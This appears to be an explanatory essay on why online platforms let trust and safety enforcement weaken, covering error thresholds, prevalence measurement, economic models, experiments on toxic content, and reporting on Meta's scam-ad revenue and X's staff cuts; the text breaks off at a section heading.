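# Why platforms let trust and safety enforcement decay, and what it implies for AI developers

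## What is abuse enforcement, and what counts as its decay?

Trust and safety refers to the staff, rules and systems an online service uses to prevent and respond to abuse by its users or advertisers. This abuse ranges from spam and fraud to harassment and the trade in child abuse images. Large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces publish rules against it. Enforcement means applying those rules by looking for violations, reviewing them, removing posts, restricting or banning accounts, and hearing appeals. AI developers now also publish rules on what people may not use their models for, and use systems to monitor for breaches.

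Enforcement decay is a lasting fall in how much rule-breaking a company catches or acts on while its published rules stay the same. This can go on for years. It is hard to tell whether it has happened at the big platforms, partly because most enforcement is not public and several quite different changes look alike from outside.

### How the profession grew and contracted

In the early years of the web, site owners and administrators moderated by hand, deleting comments and blocking spammers one at a time. Almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by the Trust & Safety Professional Association.

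American law left companies free to decide how strictly to police most kinds of abuse, so enforcement was largely a business decision. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields online services from liability for most of what third parties post and protects the services' freedom to moderate it. The legal history *Section 230* (2025) ranks it as the most important internet law and among the most flawed. The statute gives no instruction on how to moderate, as Jackson (2025) notes in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, so companies wrote their own rules and procedures and copied from competitors.

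The auction site eBay was using the phrase "trust and safety" by about 1999. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) uses company documents to trace how eBay's trust and safety department took shape as the company grew from a startup into a listed multinational. eBay's founder had wanted a community that policed itself, while its later chief executive wanted a "well-lit marketplace" under central control. Trust and safety reconciled the two by presenting corporate control as protection of users, and other platforms adopted the model.

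Social media turned trust and safety from a company department into a profession. Citron and Waldman (2026) write in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that by the mid-2010s the biggest companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work. Citron had advised many of the companies, and Waldman had studied them from outside. The field gained a professional association in 2020, a journal in 2021 and an annual conference, TrustCon, in 2022. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, cites an estimate that more than 100,000 people work in the field worldwide.

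Trust and safety teams began shrinking in late 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter and cut half its workforce. Rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft made trust and safety work more precarious, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). TikTok has cut trust and safety jobs two years in a row, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). By June 2026, AI was doing half of all content review at Meta, and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

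Citron and Waldman accept that companies have been firing safety staff and removing safety features, but they think the field is changing rather than collapsing. In their account, a broad effort to keep online spaces healthy is becoming a compliance office that produces the paperwork new laws require. Workers at TrustCon in 2025 gave Platformer a similar but less gloomy account, saying that their jobs were mostly unchanged and that much of their effort was going into new child safety laws. Jackson doubts that compliance culture has much to do with the recent spread of AI spam and violent hate speech, and blames companies that do not seem to care about the consequences. Jackson also faults Citron and Waldman for leaving politics out of most of their paper, since social pressure and the threat of regulation lay behind many of the field's achievements.

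This argument is largely about people and their purposes, and it cannot establish how much abuse gets through. For example, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees described "skeleton teams" and wrongful removals to the Guardian. Meta responded that in tests its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. If those figures hold up across languages and kinds of abuse, a company could cut most of its reviewers and enforce its rules better than before.

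### One scam advertisement, step by step

In September 2024, a Facebook user posted an AI-manipulated video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to recommend an app for playing Plinko, a gambling game. The voice, which was out of sync with his lips, promised that average players could earn more than a schoolteacher or a bus driver, and the download link led to a different game. The post also ran as an advertisement, because Facebook lets users pay to "boost" posts. The case reached the Oversight Board, a body that Meta established and funds to hear appeals against its moderation decisions. The board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* describes every stage of the case.

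Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* bans ads that use deceptive practices, including those meant to scam people out of money. Meta's more detailed guidelines forbid using a famous person's image as bait. A separate rule for ordinary posts forbids impersonating a famous person to defraud people.

**Detection.** Automated tools check ads before they run, usually within 24 hours. They can review an ad's images, video, text and targeting, as well as the page the ad links to. Meta concedes that this review may miss violations, and the Plinko ad got through.

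Automated tools of this type often produce a score, and the company acts when the score reaches its enforcement threshold, which sets how certain the system must be that something breaks the rules. *FlexGuard* (2026), a research system for content moderation, gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100 and acts at 20 under a strict setting, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. A strict or moderate service would block an ad that scores 50, and a loose service would run it, even if all three had published the same rule. Meta's threshold for banning an advertiser was 95% certainty of fraud, according to documents that Reuters obtained.

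**Human review.** More than 50 users reported the Plinko post, which drew over 600,000 views. Meta did not prioritise the first complainant's report or appeal for human review. Human review might not have helped anyway. Blackwell describes a typical commercial moderator as judging hundreds of items a day, in seconds each, and Meta let only specialised teams, not its bulk reviewers, apply the rule on fake personas. Meta reasoned that someone had to check whether the celebrity had endorsed the product, and that bulk reviewers in different regions would interpret "fake persona" differently.

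Some services look for violations without waiting for complaints. *RAVEN* (2025) describes an ad-review pipeline in which people also inspect random samples of ads already running, to find violations the automated review missed and to spot new types.

A company can penalize abuse by rejecting a single ad or by barring a whole business account from advertising. Meta disabled the Plinko ad, but this did not trigger a review of the underlying post, which stayed up. Meta removed the post and put a strike on the user's profile only after the Board picked the case.

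**Appeal.** Advertisers can contest a rejection, and users can contest a decision to leave content up. In May 2025 the Board ruled that the post should have come down. It also recommended that Meta give bulk reviewers a list of telltale signs, such as mismatched sound and picture, and let them enforce the rule. Meta marked that recommendation "assessing feasibility" on its page about the case. The Board had also searched Meta's public ad library for "Plinko app" and found more than 3,900 active ads, several with similar AI-generated endorsements.

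### Two kinds of error

A false negative is a violation that the company misses, like the Plinko ad. A false positive is a legitimate item that it acts against by mistake. In another Oversight Board case, Meta removed a post that warned people about job scams, then restored it after its own experts reviewed it and recognised an attempt to educate.

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, because some honest items look like dishonest ones and vice versa. Some real celebrities promote real betting apps, and some scams look respectable. Suppose a service scores 10,000 ads, of which 200 are scams. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is general.

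| Act at a score of | Scams blocked | Scams missed | Honest ads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 80 | 50 |
| 40 | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| 20 | 190 | 10 | 900 |

Lowering the threshold blocks more scams but also more honest ads. At a threshold of 40, the service blocks only about 2% of honest ads, yet it blocks more honest ads than scams because honest ads are so much more common. To miss fewer scams and block fewer honest ads at the same time, the company needs a better classifier or more information, such as from advertiser verification, which means checking a buyer's identity before their ad runs.

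The Board concluded that Meta was probably tolerating a significant amount of scam content to avoid wrongly removing a small number of genuine endorsements. It inferred this from public reporting and incident databases, not from Meta's internal error rates. The inference is consistent with who complains, since a wrongly blocked advertiser notices at once and can appeal, while many people who see a scam never recognise it as one.

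### Measuring what gets through

The usual measure of what users are exposed to is prevalence, the share of what they see that breaks the rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, set out how Pinterest estimates it every day:

prevalence = views of violating items ÷ views of all items

Prevalence counts views, so a scam nobody saw adds nothing to it, and one with 600,000 views adds a great deal. Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain very few. Pinterest therefore samples popular and risky-looking items more heavily, then weights each item to correct for its chance of selection. An AI model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels. Pinterest's enforcement scores affect which items are sampled but not whether an item counts as a violation, so the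 estimate stays comparable when the company changes its thresholds. User reports cannot replace this estimate. At Pinterest they correlate only weakly with prevalence, partly because people do not report harmful content they went looking for.

The labeller makes both kinds of error too. If it recognises a share *r* of true violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless items, the corrected prevalence is (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*). With a measured prevalence of 1.2%, *r* at 90% and *f* at 0.5%, the corrected prevalence is about 0.8%. A small drift in the labeller's error rates could therefore be mistaken for a sizeable change in abuse.

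Other statistics measure different things, and a company can do very well on one and poorly on another. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in 2021, it found over 97% before any user reported it. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) cautions that this rate does not show what the company misses, and calls prevalence its most important metric. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reports that, according to internal documents, Facebook acted on 3 to 5% of hate speech. These figures can all be true, because hate speech can be a tiny part of everything people view even when the company leaves most of it up.

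### Decay and its look-alikes

Removal counts are easy to misread because they can rise while enforcement gets worse. Suppose a platform faces 1,000,000 attempts at abuse in one year and catches 90% of them, so it removes 900,000 and users see 100,000. The next year there are 2,000,000 attempts and the platform catches 80%, so it removes 1,600,000 and users see 400,000. The company can truthfully announce that removals rose by 78%, even though users saw four times as much abuse.

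Part of that increase is not decay, because attackers tried twice as often. Even if the platform had still caught 90%, users would have seen 200,000 items. The other 200,000 got through because the catch rate fell, and it may have fallen because attackers became more skilful. Running the first year's scams through the second year's system can test this. If the system still stops 90% of them, attackers have changed their methods, but if it stops fewer, enforcement has weakened. A company that has stopped updating its tools would still pass this test, so detecting that change requires a record of how quickly the company responds to new tricks.

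Policy loosening is a change to the written rules that allows something they used to forbid. Comparing dated copies of the rules shows the change, but loosening can also distort measurements of abuse. Pinterest labels each item under the policy in force that day, so a looser policy would immediately lower measured prevalence even if users saw the same content. Dobi and colleagues address this by keeping every version of a policy and relabelling older samples for comparison. A platform can also loosen its rules and reduce enforcement at the same time. In January 2025, Meta added exceptions to its hate speech rules and, separately, scaled back automated detection. The exceptions are policy loosening, while reduced detection under the rules that remain is decay if it lasts and more abuse gets through, even though Meta announced it.

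A deliberate correction of over-enforcement is the hardest change to tell apart from decay, because a company that raises its threshold to spare honest users also lets more abuse through. The way to distinguish them is to compare how many honest users the change spares with how much more abuse it admits. In the invented table above, moving the threshold from 20 to 40 spares 700 honest ads and admits 30 more scams, which many people would call a fair correction. Moving it from 40 to 60 spares 150 and admits 40, which is much harder to defend as a correction. Judging a real case requires both error rates from before and after the change, measured by checking a random sample of removals for mistakes and a random sample of what stayed up for missed abuse.

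Google's advertising figures for 2025 show how little enforcement totals reveal on their own. Google removed 8.3 billion ads, up from 5.1 billion the year before, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Removed 8.3 Billion Ads* (2026). Over the same period, it suspended more than a third fewer advertiser accounts, down from 39.2 million to 24.9 million, according to PPC Land. Google credits its Gemini models with sharply reducing mistaken suspensions and says it stopped over 99% of violating ads before they ran, according to Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads*. But that percentage can only cover ads that Google recognised as violations. Suspensions may well have fallen because Google made fewer mistakes, but they would also have fallen if it had become more lenient with bad advertisers. The way to tell is to sample the ads people were shown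 and judge them all under one fixed version of the rules.

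## Does advertising revenue weaken enforcement, and how?

Social media companies earn the vast majority of their revenue from advertising, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). This gives them reasons both to enforce their rules and to hold back. Abuse drives away some users and advertisers, but abusive posts can also hold people's attention, and fraudulent advertisers pay for their ads too. Economists have modelled how a profit-seeking platform would weigh these effects and have tested part of the answer in experiments. For fraud, the best evidence comes from leaked internal Meta documents.

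### What economic theory predicts

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model a platform that moderates only to make money. Its users differ in how extreme their posts are, on a scale x that runs evenly from 0 to 1. Posting is worth αx to each user, so more extreme people enjoy it more. Reading is worth v, less an amount for every post more extreme than the user's own. The platform picks a cut-off y and removes everything above it, and people whose posts it removes leave. For someone who stays, the total benefit is

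U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

where the last term is the annoyance from all the posts between x and y. People use the platform if this total is at least zero or, where there is a fee, at least as large as the fee.

An advertising platform earns the same amount from every user, so it wants as many users as possible. Removing the most extreme users loses the revenue from them, but it makes the feed more pleasant, so milder people join. If users care enough about reading compared with posting (α < √(2v)), more people join than are removed. The platform then tightens its cut-off, y, until even the mildest person joins, at y = √(2v). It goes no further because removing anyone else would only shrink the audience.

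A subscription platform must give its users enough benefit to cover a fee p. To keep the mildest users, it must set its cut-off at √(2(v − p)), which is stricter than the advertising platform's whenever the fee is above zero. At the most profitable fee, the cut-off is √(2v/3). The figures below come from these formulas with v = 0.25 and α = 0.2, the values in one of Liu and colleagues' illustrations.

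| Type of moderation | Removes posts above | Share of people who use the platform |
|---|---|---|
| None, with advertising | – | 47% |
| Most profitable with advertising | 0.71 | 71% |
| Best for users as a group | 0.61 | 61% |
| Most profitable with subscriptions | 0.41 | 41% |

Advertising platforms still have an incentive to moderate. In some markets an advertising platform moderates when a subscription platform does not, because the subscription fee has already deterred the mild users whom moderation would please. But when both moderate, the advertising platform is more lenient. It is also more lenient than would be best for users as a group, because it keeps people who add to the audience even when they annoy others more than they benefit themselves.

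Liu and colleagues also model the mistakes that real moderation systems make. Their system removes a post above the cut-off with probability ½ + k and a post below it with probability ½ − k, so it is perfect when k is ½ and no better than a coin toss when k is 0. A subscription platform always prefers the perfect system, but an advertising platform may prefer a flawed one even if the perfect one is free. When accuracy is near perfect, a few more errors leave some extreme posts up, and extreme users come back. The same errors remove some mild users' posts, but fewer mild users leave than extreme users return, so the audience grows. If users strongly mind losing a post, however, errors drive away too many of them, and the advertising platform also prefers accuracy.

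Liu and colleagues' model implies that the technological limits executives often blame for weak enforcement could be partly a choice. The evidence for the model is thin. Among 103 social media sites, Liu and colleagues found only two that did not moderate, both funded by subscriptions, and sites funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. They call these findings inconclusive. Their model also assumes a single platform and no advertisers who object to appearing next to abuse.

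The model fits offensive posts better than fraud, because a scammer who buys ads is a paying customer and much of the harm is money that victims lose off the platform. *Foundations For Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that market incentives alone will not make platforms police such wrongdoers, because many of the harms reach beyond the platform's own network, many wrongdoers could not pay court-ordered compensation, and platforms earn money from the engagement that wrongdoers bring.

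### Experiments with hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment testing whether abuse holds attention. In July 2022, the team recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants. A classifier estimated the share of human raters who would call each text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, usually within half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap.

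The extension hid about 7% of posts and comments, and this cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The platforms went on offering both groups equally toxic material, so their algorithms had not adapted to the change. People whose feeds were cleaner used the sites less:

| Change per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9% | no clear change | −7% |
| Ads shown | −27% | −6% (weak evidence) | not measured |
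| Ads clicked | −19% | −20% | not measured |

Clicks fell because people saw fewer ads, not because they clicked on a smaller share of them. The estimated loss in advertising revenue was about $440 across all participants, or some 60 cents each over six weeks, which matters only when multiplied across as many users as these companies have. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social networks such as Reddit. A platform that removes toxic content when its rivals don't may therefore lose some of its audience to them. But people who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

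Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026 and still conclude that reducing toxicity lowers engagement on platforms. The evidence is strongest for Facebook. The sample was small and consisted of heavy desktop users, and the overall effect is weaker under a stricter statistical method. A post that three in ten raters would call toxic may be merely rude, and platforms' rules allow a lot of rudeness. The experiment therefore measures the value of toxic posts to a platform rather than the effect of enforcing its rules.

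The experiment also changed the feeds of only a few hundred people. If a platform moderated everyone's feed, people silenced by harassment might start posting again. Jiménez Durán found signs of this in an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022). Reporting hateful posts on Twitter made the people they attacked more active, and did not make the people who wrote them less active. Jiménez Durán concluded that moderation slightly increases advertising revenue.

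The way a platform reduces abuse also seems to affect how much people use it. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on an Indian platform resembling TikTok, in which some users got randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed. They viewed 27% fewer toxic posts but spent 35% less time on the platform, probably because the whole feed had become less interesting. By contrast, in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test ranking algorithms that could add posts as well as hide them on Facebook, X and Reddit. They report less polarisation and no loss of engagement in a study where more than 9,000 people kept the extension for at least a week.

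Hiding toxic posts may not be good for the people who would have seen them, either. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) repeated the hiding experiment with 664 desktop users and found that symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations, perhaps because people felt lonelier. A platform that leaves rude posts up is therefore not necessarily putting profit before its users' wellbeing, but it can't use that defence for leaving up scams.

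### What Meta earned from scam advertisements

In late 2025, Reuters reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham described internal Meta documents that staff in finance, lobbying, engineering and safety had written over four years. Their stories won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes reprint them.

Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. Meta also estimated that it showed users "higher risk" scam ads, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. These last two estimates are reasonably consistent with each other, since they imply a price of about $1.30 per thousand showings. That is lower than the $6.72 that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give for Facebook in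 the United States in 2022, but most of Meta's users live in countries where ads are cheaper.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it included many legitimate ads, that Meta had later found the true number to be lower, and that the company had made the estimate to validate its planned spending on fighting fraud. He declined to give the lower number. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta also said fraud makes up less than 10% of revenue, but again gave no alternative figure, so the claim doesn't show whether the share is just under 10% or much lower.

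Meta's ad targeting made the problem worse because it follows people's interests, so anyone who clicked on a scam ad was likely to see more of them. Meta's narrow written rules also made it worse. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, which included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have caught them.

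### What a 95% threshold implies

Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers implies a view of how costly each kind of error is. Let p be the probability of fraud, H the harm if a fraudster stays, and B the cost of wrongly banning an honest advertiser. Banning is right when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the harm it can be expected to do:

pH > (1 − p)B

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so B/H = p/(1 − p). When p is 0.95, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A company that bans only at 95% acts as though one wrongful ban were as bad as letting 19 fraudsters carry on. At a threshold of 80% the ratio would be 4, and at 50% the two errors would count equally. If Meta rated 1,000 advertisers at 90%, about 900 of them would be fraudsters, and all 1,000 would keep their accounts.

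An honest small business can lose a lot when a platform bans it, but it can appeal. People who lose their savings to a scam usually cannot get the money back. A wrongful ban seems unlikely to be 19 times as harmful as such a scam.

The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate. If only 80% of the advertisers that Meta rates at 95% are really fraudsters, the true ratio is 4, not 19. The calculation also assumes that a ban is the only way to stop a scam. Meta can instead reject a single ad and leave the account open, so the ratio applies only to the decision to ban.

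The formula leaves out revenue, which may be the real explanation. Let R be what the platform earns from the advertiser, and s the share of H that the platform itself ends up bearing, through fines, compensation or lost users. A ban costs R whether or not the advertiser is honest, so a company that cares only about money bans when

p > (R + B)/(sH + B)

As an invented example, suppose H is $1,000, B is $100 and R is $50. If the company bore all of the harm, it would ban anyone it thought 14% likely to be a fraudster. If it bore a tenth, it would wait for 75%. If it bore a twentieth, it would not ban anyone, however certain it was. A high threshold can therefore come from concern for honest advertisers or from the fact that someone else pays for the fraud, and we cannot tell which from the 95% figure alone.

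### Penalty bids, strikes and guardrails

Businesses buy ads from Meta in automated auctions, and in 2024 the company began making suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more than others to win. It called these surcharges "penalty bids". They should reduce the number of scams people see, but Meta still earns money from the ones that get through. For example, if suspects paid 25% more per ad and won 30% fewer auctions, Meta would still collect 87.5% of what they paid before, whereas a ban would end that revenue entirely.

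Stone said the policy was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. If so, the policy did not earn Meta more than doing nothing would have. But a ban is the more relevant comparison, and unlike a ban, the policy let Meta keep income from advertisers it already believed were probably criminals.

Meta also gave repeat offenders many chances. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, according to a 2024 document. Some of the bigger spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Reuters printed no reply from Meta on this point. Ad volume could explain part of the gap, because an advertiser that runs more ads can collect more strikes even if a smaller share of its ads break the rules.

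But size does not excuse every case. Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 biggest advertisers worldwide, and Meta found that more than half of its ads broke the rules on deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze but did not say when. Reuters looked for the advertiser's listed address in a mountain town and found a residential street but no such address.

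The clearest link between revenue and enforcement was a revenue guardrail, an internal limit on how much income an enforcement team may cost the company. In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion, according to a document from that February. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and added that the limit covered honest ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. A more accurate classifier would therefore let the team remove more fraud within the limit, but even with a perfect one, the team would have to stop once the lost revenue reached $135 million.

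Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's own targets give this some support, because the first planned cut, of 2.8 percentage points, is far more than 0.15%. After a meeting with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives decided to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

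Both numbers can still be real. When Meta blocks a scam ad, another bidder can take the slot, so Meta loses only the difference between the two bids. A small limit on net losses could therefore allow Meta to remove ads worth much more. The manager also wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails", which sounds more like a limit than a forecast.

The threat of fines gave Meta little financial reason to remove scam ads. The company expected penalties of up to $1 billion over these ads. But according to a document from November 2024, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskier scam ads alone, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. At that rate, Meta would earn back a $1 billion fine in less than two months. The same document said that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily agree to vet advertisers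 more closely. Stone denied that this was company policy.

All this describes how strict Meta was, but doesn't show that it was getting less strict. In some ways it was probably improving, since it rated scam ads a "low severity" problem in 2022 and by 2024 had targets for reducing them. To show decay, we need a case where enforcement was working and then weakened.

### The rise and fall of the China team

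The Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram in China but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers reached $18.4 billion in 2024, more than a tenth of its total. The company calculated that about 19% of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta set up a team to deal with this, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell from 19% to 9%. Then, according to a document from late 2024, the team was asked to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on accepting new Chinese ad agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By the middle of 2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

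Stone said that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded, and that Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Meta said that it had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months. Stone also said that teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). None of these statements rules out the share having gone back up.

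The violating share could also have risen because legitimate advertisers spent less, even with no change in fraud. The shopping companies Shein and Temu, which were not part of the fraud problem, together spent about $17 million a day in mid-2024, roughly a third of Meta's Chinese revenue. But even if both had stopped advertising, a violating share of 9% would have risen only to about 13.6%.

The new agencies do not explain much of the increase either. Those that Meta verified in 2024 brought in $240 million a year. Half of that, $120 million, came from ads that broke the rules, which is well under 1% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta also reimposed the freeze in late 2024, which Stone attributed to the agencies' misconduct. Most of the increase probably came from advertisers and agencies that were already there.

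Scammers may also have become more active or more skilful. Stone said that scams were "spiking across the internet". Yet Meta also says that user reports of scam ads fell by more than half worldwide over roughly the same period, which is hard to reconcile with a general surge on its platforms. The stories do not include figures for other countries over the same months, which would help to settle the question. Even so, the timing makes the end of the team's work the most likely main cause. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Meta changed its written rules, so this looks like enforcement decay rather than policy loosening.

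There is also direct evidence that revenue affected the decisions. In February 2025, managers dropped the aim of making Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere, and decided only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this was part of focusing on the most serious harms worldwide. In May, staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had bought $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protections. When an automated system flagged an ad from one of these accounts, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen.

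One employee asked whether Meta would punish the big agencies that controlled the accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing a few accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total. It first wanted to check that staff working on ad growth would not object. Meta told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

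Rob Leathern, who once ran Facebook's business integrity work, told Lazarus that to lower violation rates like these, a platform can measure them for each partner and "just fire your worst-performing customers". He also warned that fraud makes people distrust advertising in general, which would eventually hurt Meta's own business. So even a company that cares only about profit could have reason to enforce more strictly if it looked far enough ahead.

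### What the leaked documents can prove

Leaked documents are good evidence of what people inside a company knew, what they proposed and what reasons they gave. Nobody wrote these for the public, and many of the damaging passages are routine notes about money. In its replies, Meta disputes how Reuters interpreted the documents, but not that they are genuine. Meta also tells investors in its public filings that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue", so this central point does not depend on the leak.

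Documents are weaker evidence of what a company did. A strategy memo may describe a plan that nobody carried out, and a limit in a spreadsheet may have had exceptions. They are also weak evidence of how much fraud there was, since the 10.1% and the 15 billion are internal estimates with unknown errors. Someone also chose which documents to leak, and only Meta can publish the rest. Meta says the leaked documents "present a selective view", which could well be right, because a large company produces a huge number of documents and the worst can look very bad.

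Meta says that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months, but this improvement is just as hard to check. The fall could mean that people saw fewer scams or that they gave up reporting them. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the about 100,000 valid reports that users filed each week about scammers messaging them, which would have given users reason to stop. For this reason, Platformer doubts that a fall in reports is worth celebrating, and it notes that no platform publishes how common scams are.

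Horwitz also tested Meta's enforcement directly, rather than relying on internal documents, by buying ads that promised a return of 10% a week. Horwitz bought them through agencies that work with Meta's Chinese partners and told the agencies that the ads would break the rules. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people, and Meta offered to write more persuasive versions with its AI tool. In an earlier attempt without a protected account, Meta's systems had immediately shut down a flagged ad. One reporter ran this test with a budget of about $300, but it supports the claim that Meta was more lenient with some paying partners.

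The documents also cannot show that advertising makes weak enforcement inevitable. Advertising revenue tempts companies to enforce less, but Google and TikTok sell ads too and have made different choices from Meta. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business found TikTok stricter and reported that Google required thorough identity checks. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

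Lawsuits may produce more evidence. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state's complaint draws on the Reuters stories, so it does not independently confirm them, but it adds examples, including an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions.

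Meta may get some of these cases dismissed before it has to hand over any documents. It has invoked Section 230 against a suit over fake investment ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). In a case about ads that impersonated two financial professionals, a federal judge in California called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*). Meta also argues that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

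Meta also points to its work with the police. In October 2026, it joined 14 other technology companies and law enforcement from ten countries in an operation against West African scam networks, described in Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026). Such operations can do good, but they do not show how Meta treats suspicious advertisers who are still paying it.

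European regulators may be better placed to find out. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was failing to protect users from scam ads, in breach of the EU's Digital Services Act, according to 15min's *EK*, a Lithuanian news report. *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the Commission wants better advertiser verification and easier reporting. The Commission had formally asked Meta a year earlier how the company manages the risks from scam ads, so its case may rest on more than the leaked documents.

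## What happens when a platform cuts its safety staff?

When Meta disbanded its China team, it kept most of its safety staff overall. Twitter, which Elon Musk renamed X in 2023, lost safety staff in nearly every department within a few months. Twitter's cuts are also the best documented, because a government regulator made the company provide figures.

### The figures X had to provide

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can legally require companies to explain how they protect users. In June 2023 it sent X a notice about online hate. *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) summarises X's answers, which compare its staff just before Musk bought the company in October 2022 with its staff at the end of May 2023.

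| Staff worldwide | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

X also became slower to respond to reports of hate. The median response time rose from 10 hours to 12 for posts and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay is more serious for direct messages because X had no automated tools to detect hate in them and relied entirely on user reports. Over the 16 months covered by the notice, X identified just 18 hateful direct messages.

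Enforcement can slow down without becoming more lenient. X agreed with 0.86% of reports of hateful conduct before the purchase and 0.75% after it, a difference eSafety did not consider significant. Reports also rose from about 3,100 a day before the purchase to about 3,800 after it, so a heavier workload may have caused some of the delay.

Even after two deadline extensions, some of X's answers were wrong, irrelevant or badly incomplete, and the regulator formally found that X had not complied. X later supplied the missing information. Nobody outside the company has audited the numbers, but X had little reason to exaggerate its own cuts.

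### Why the engineers may matter more than the total

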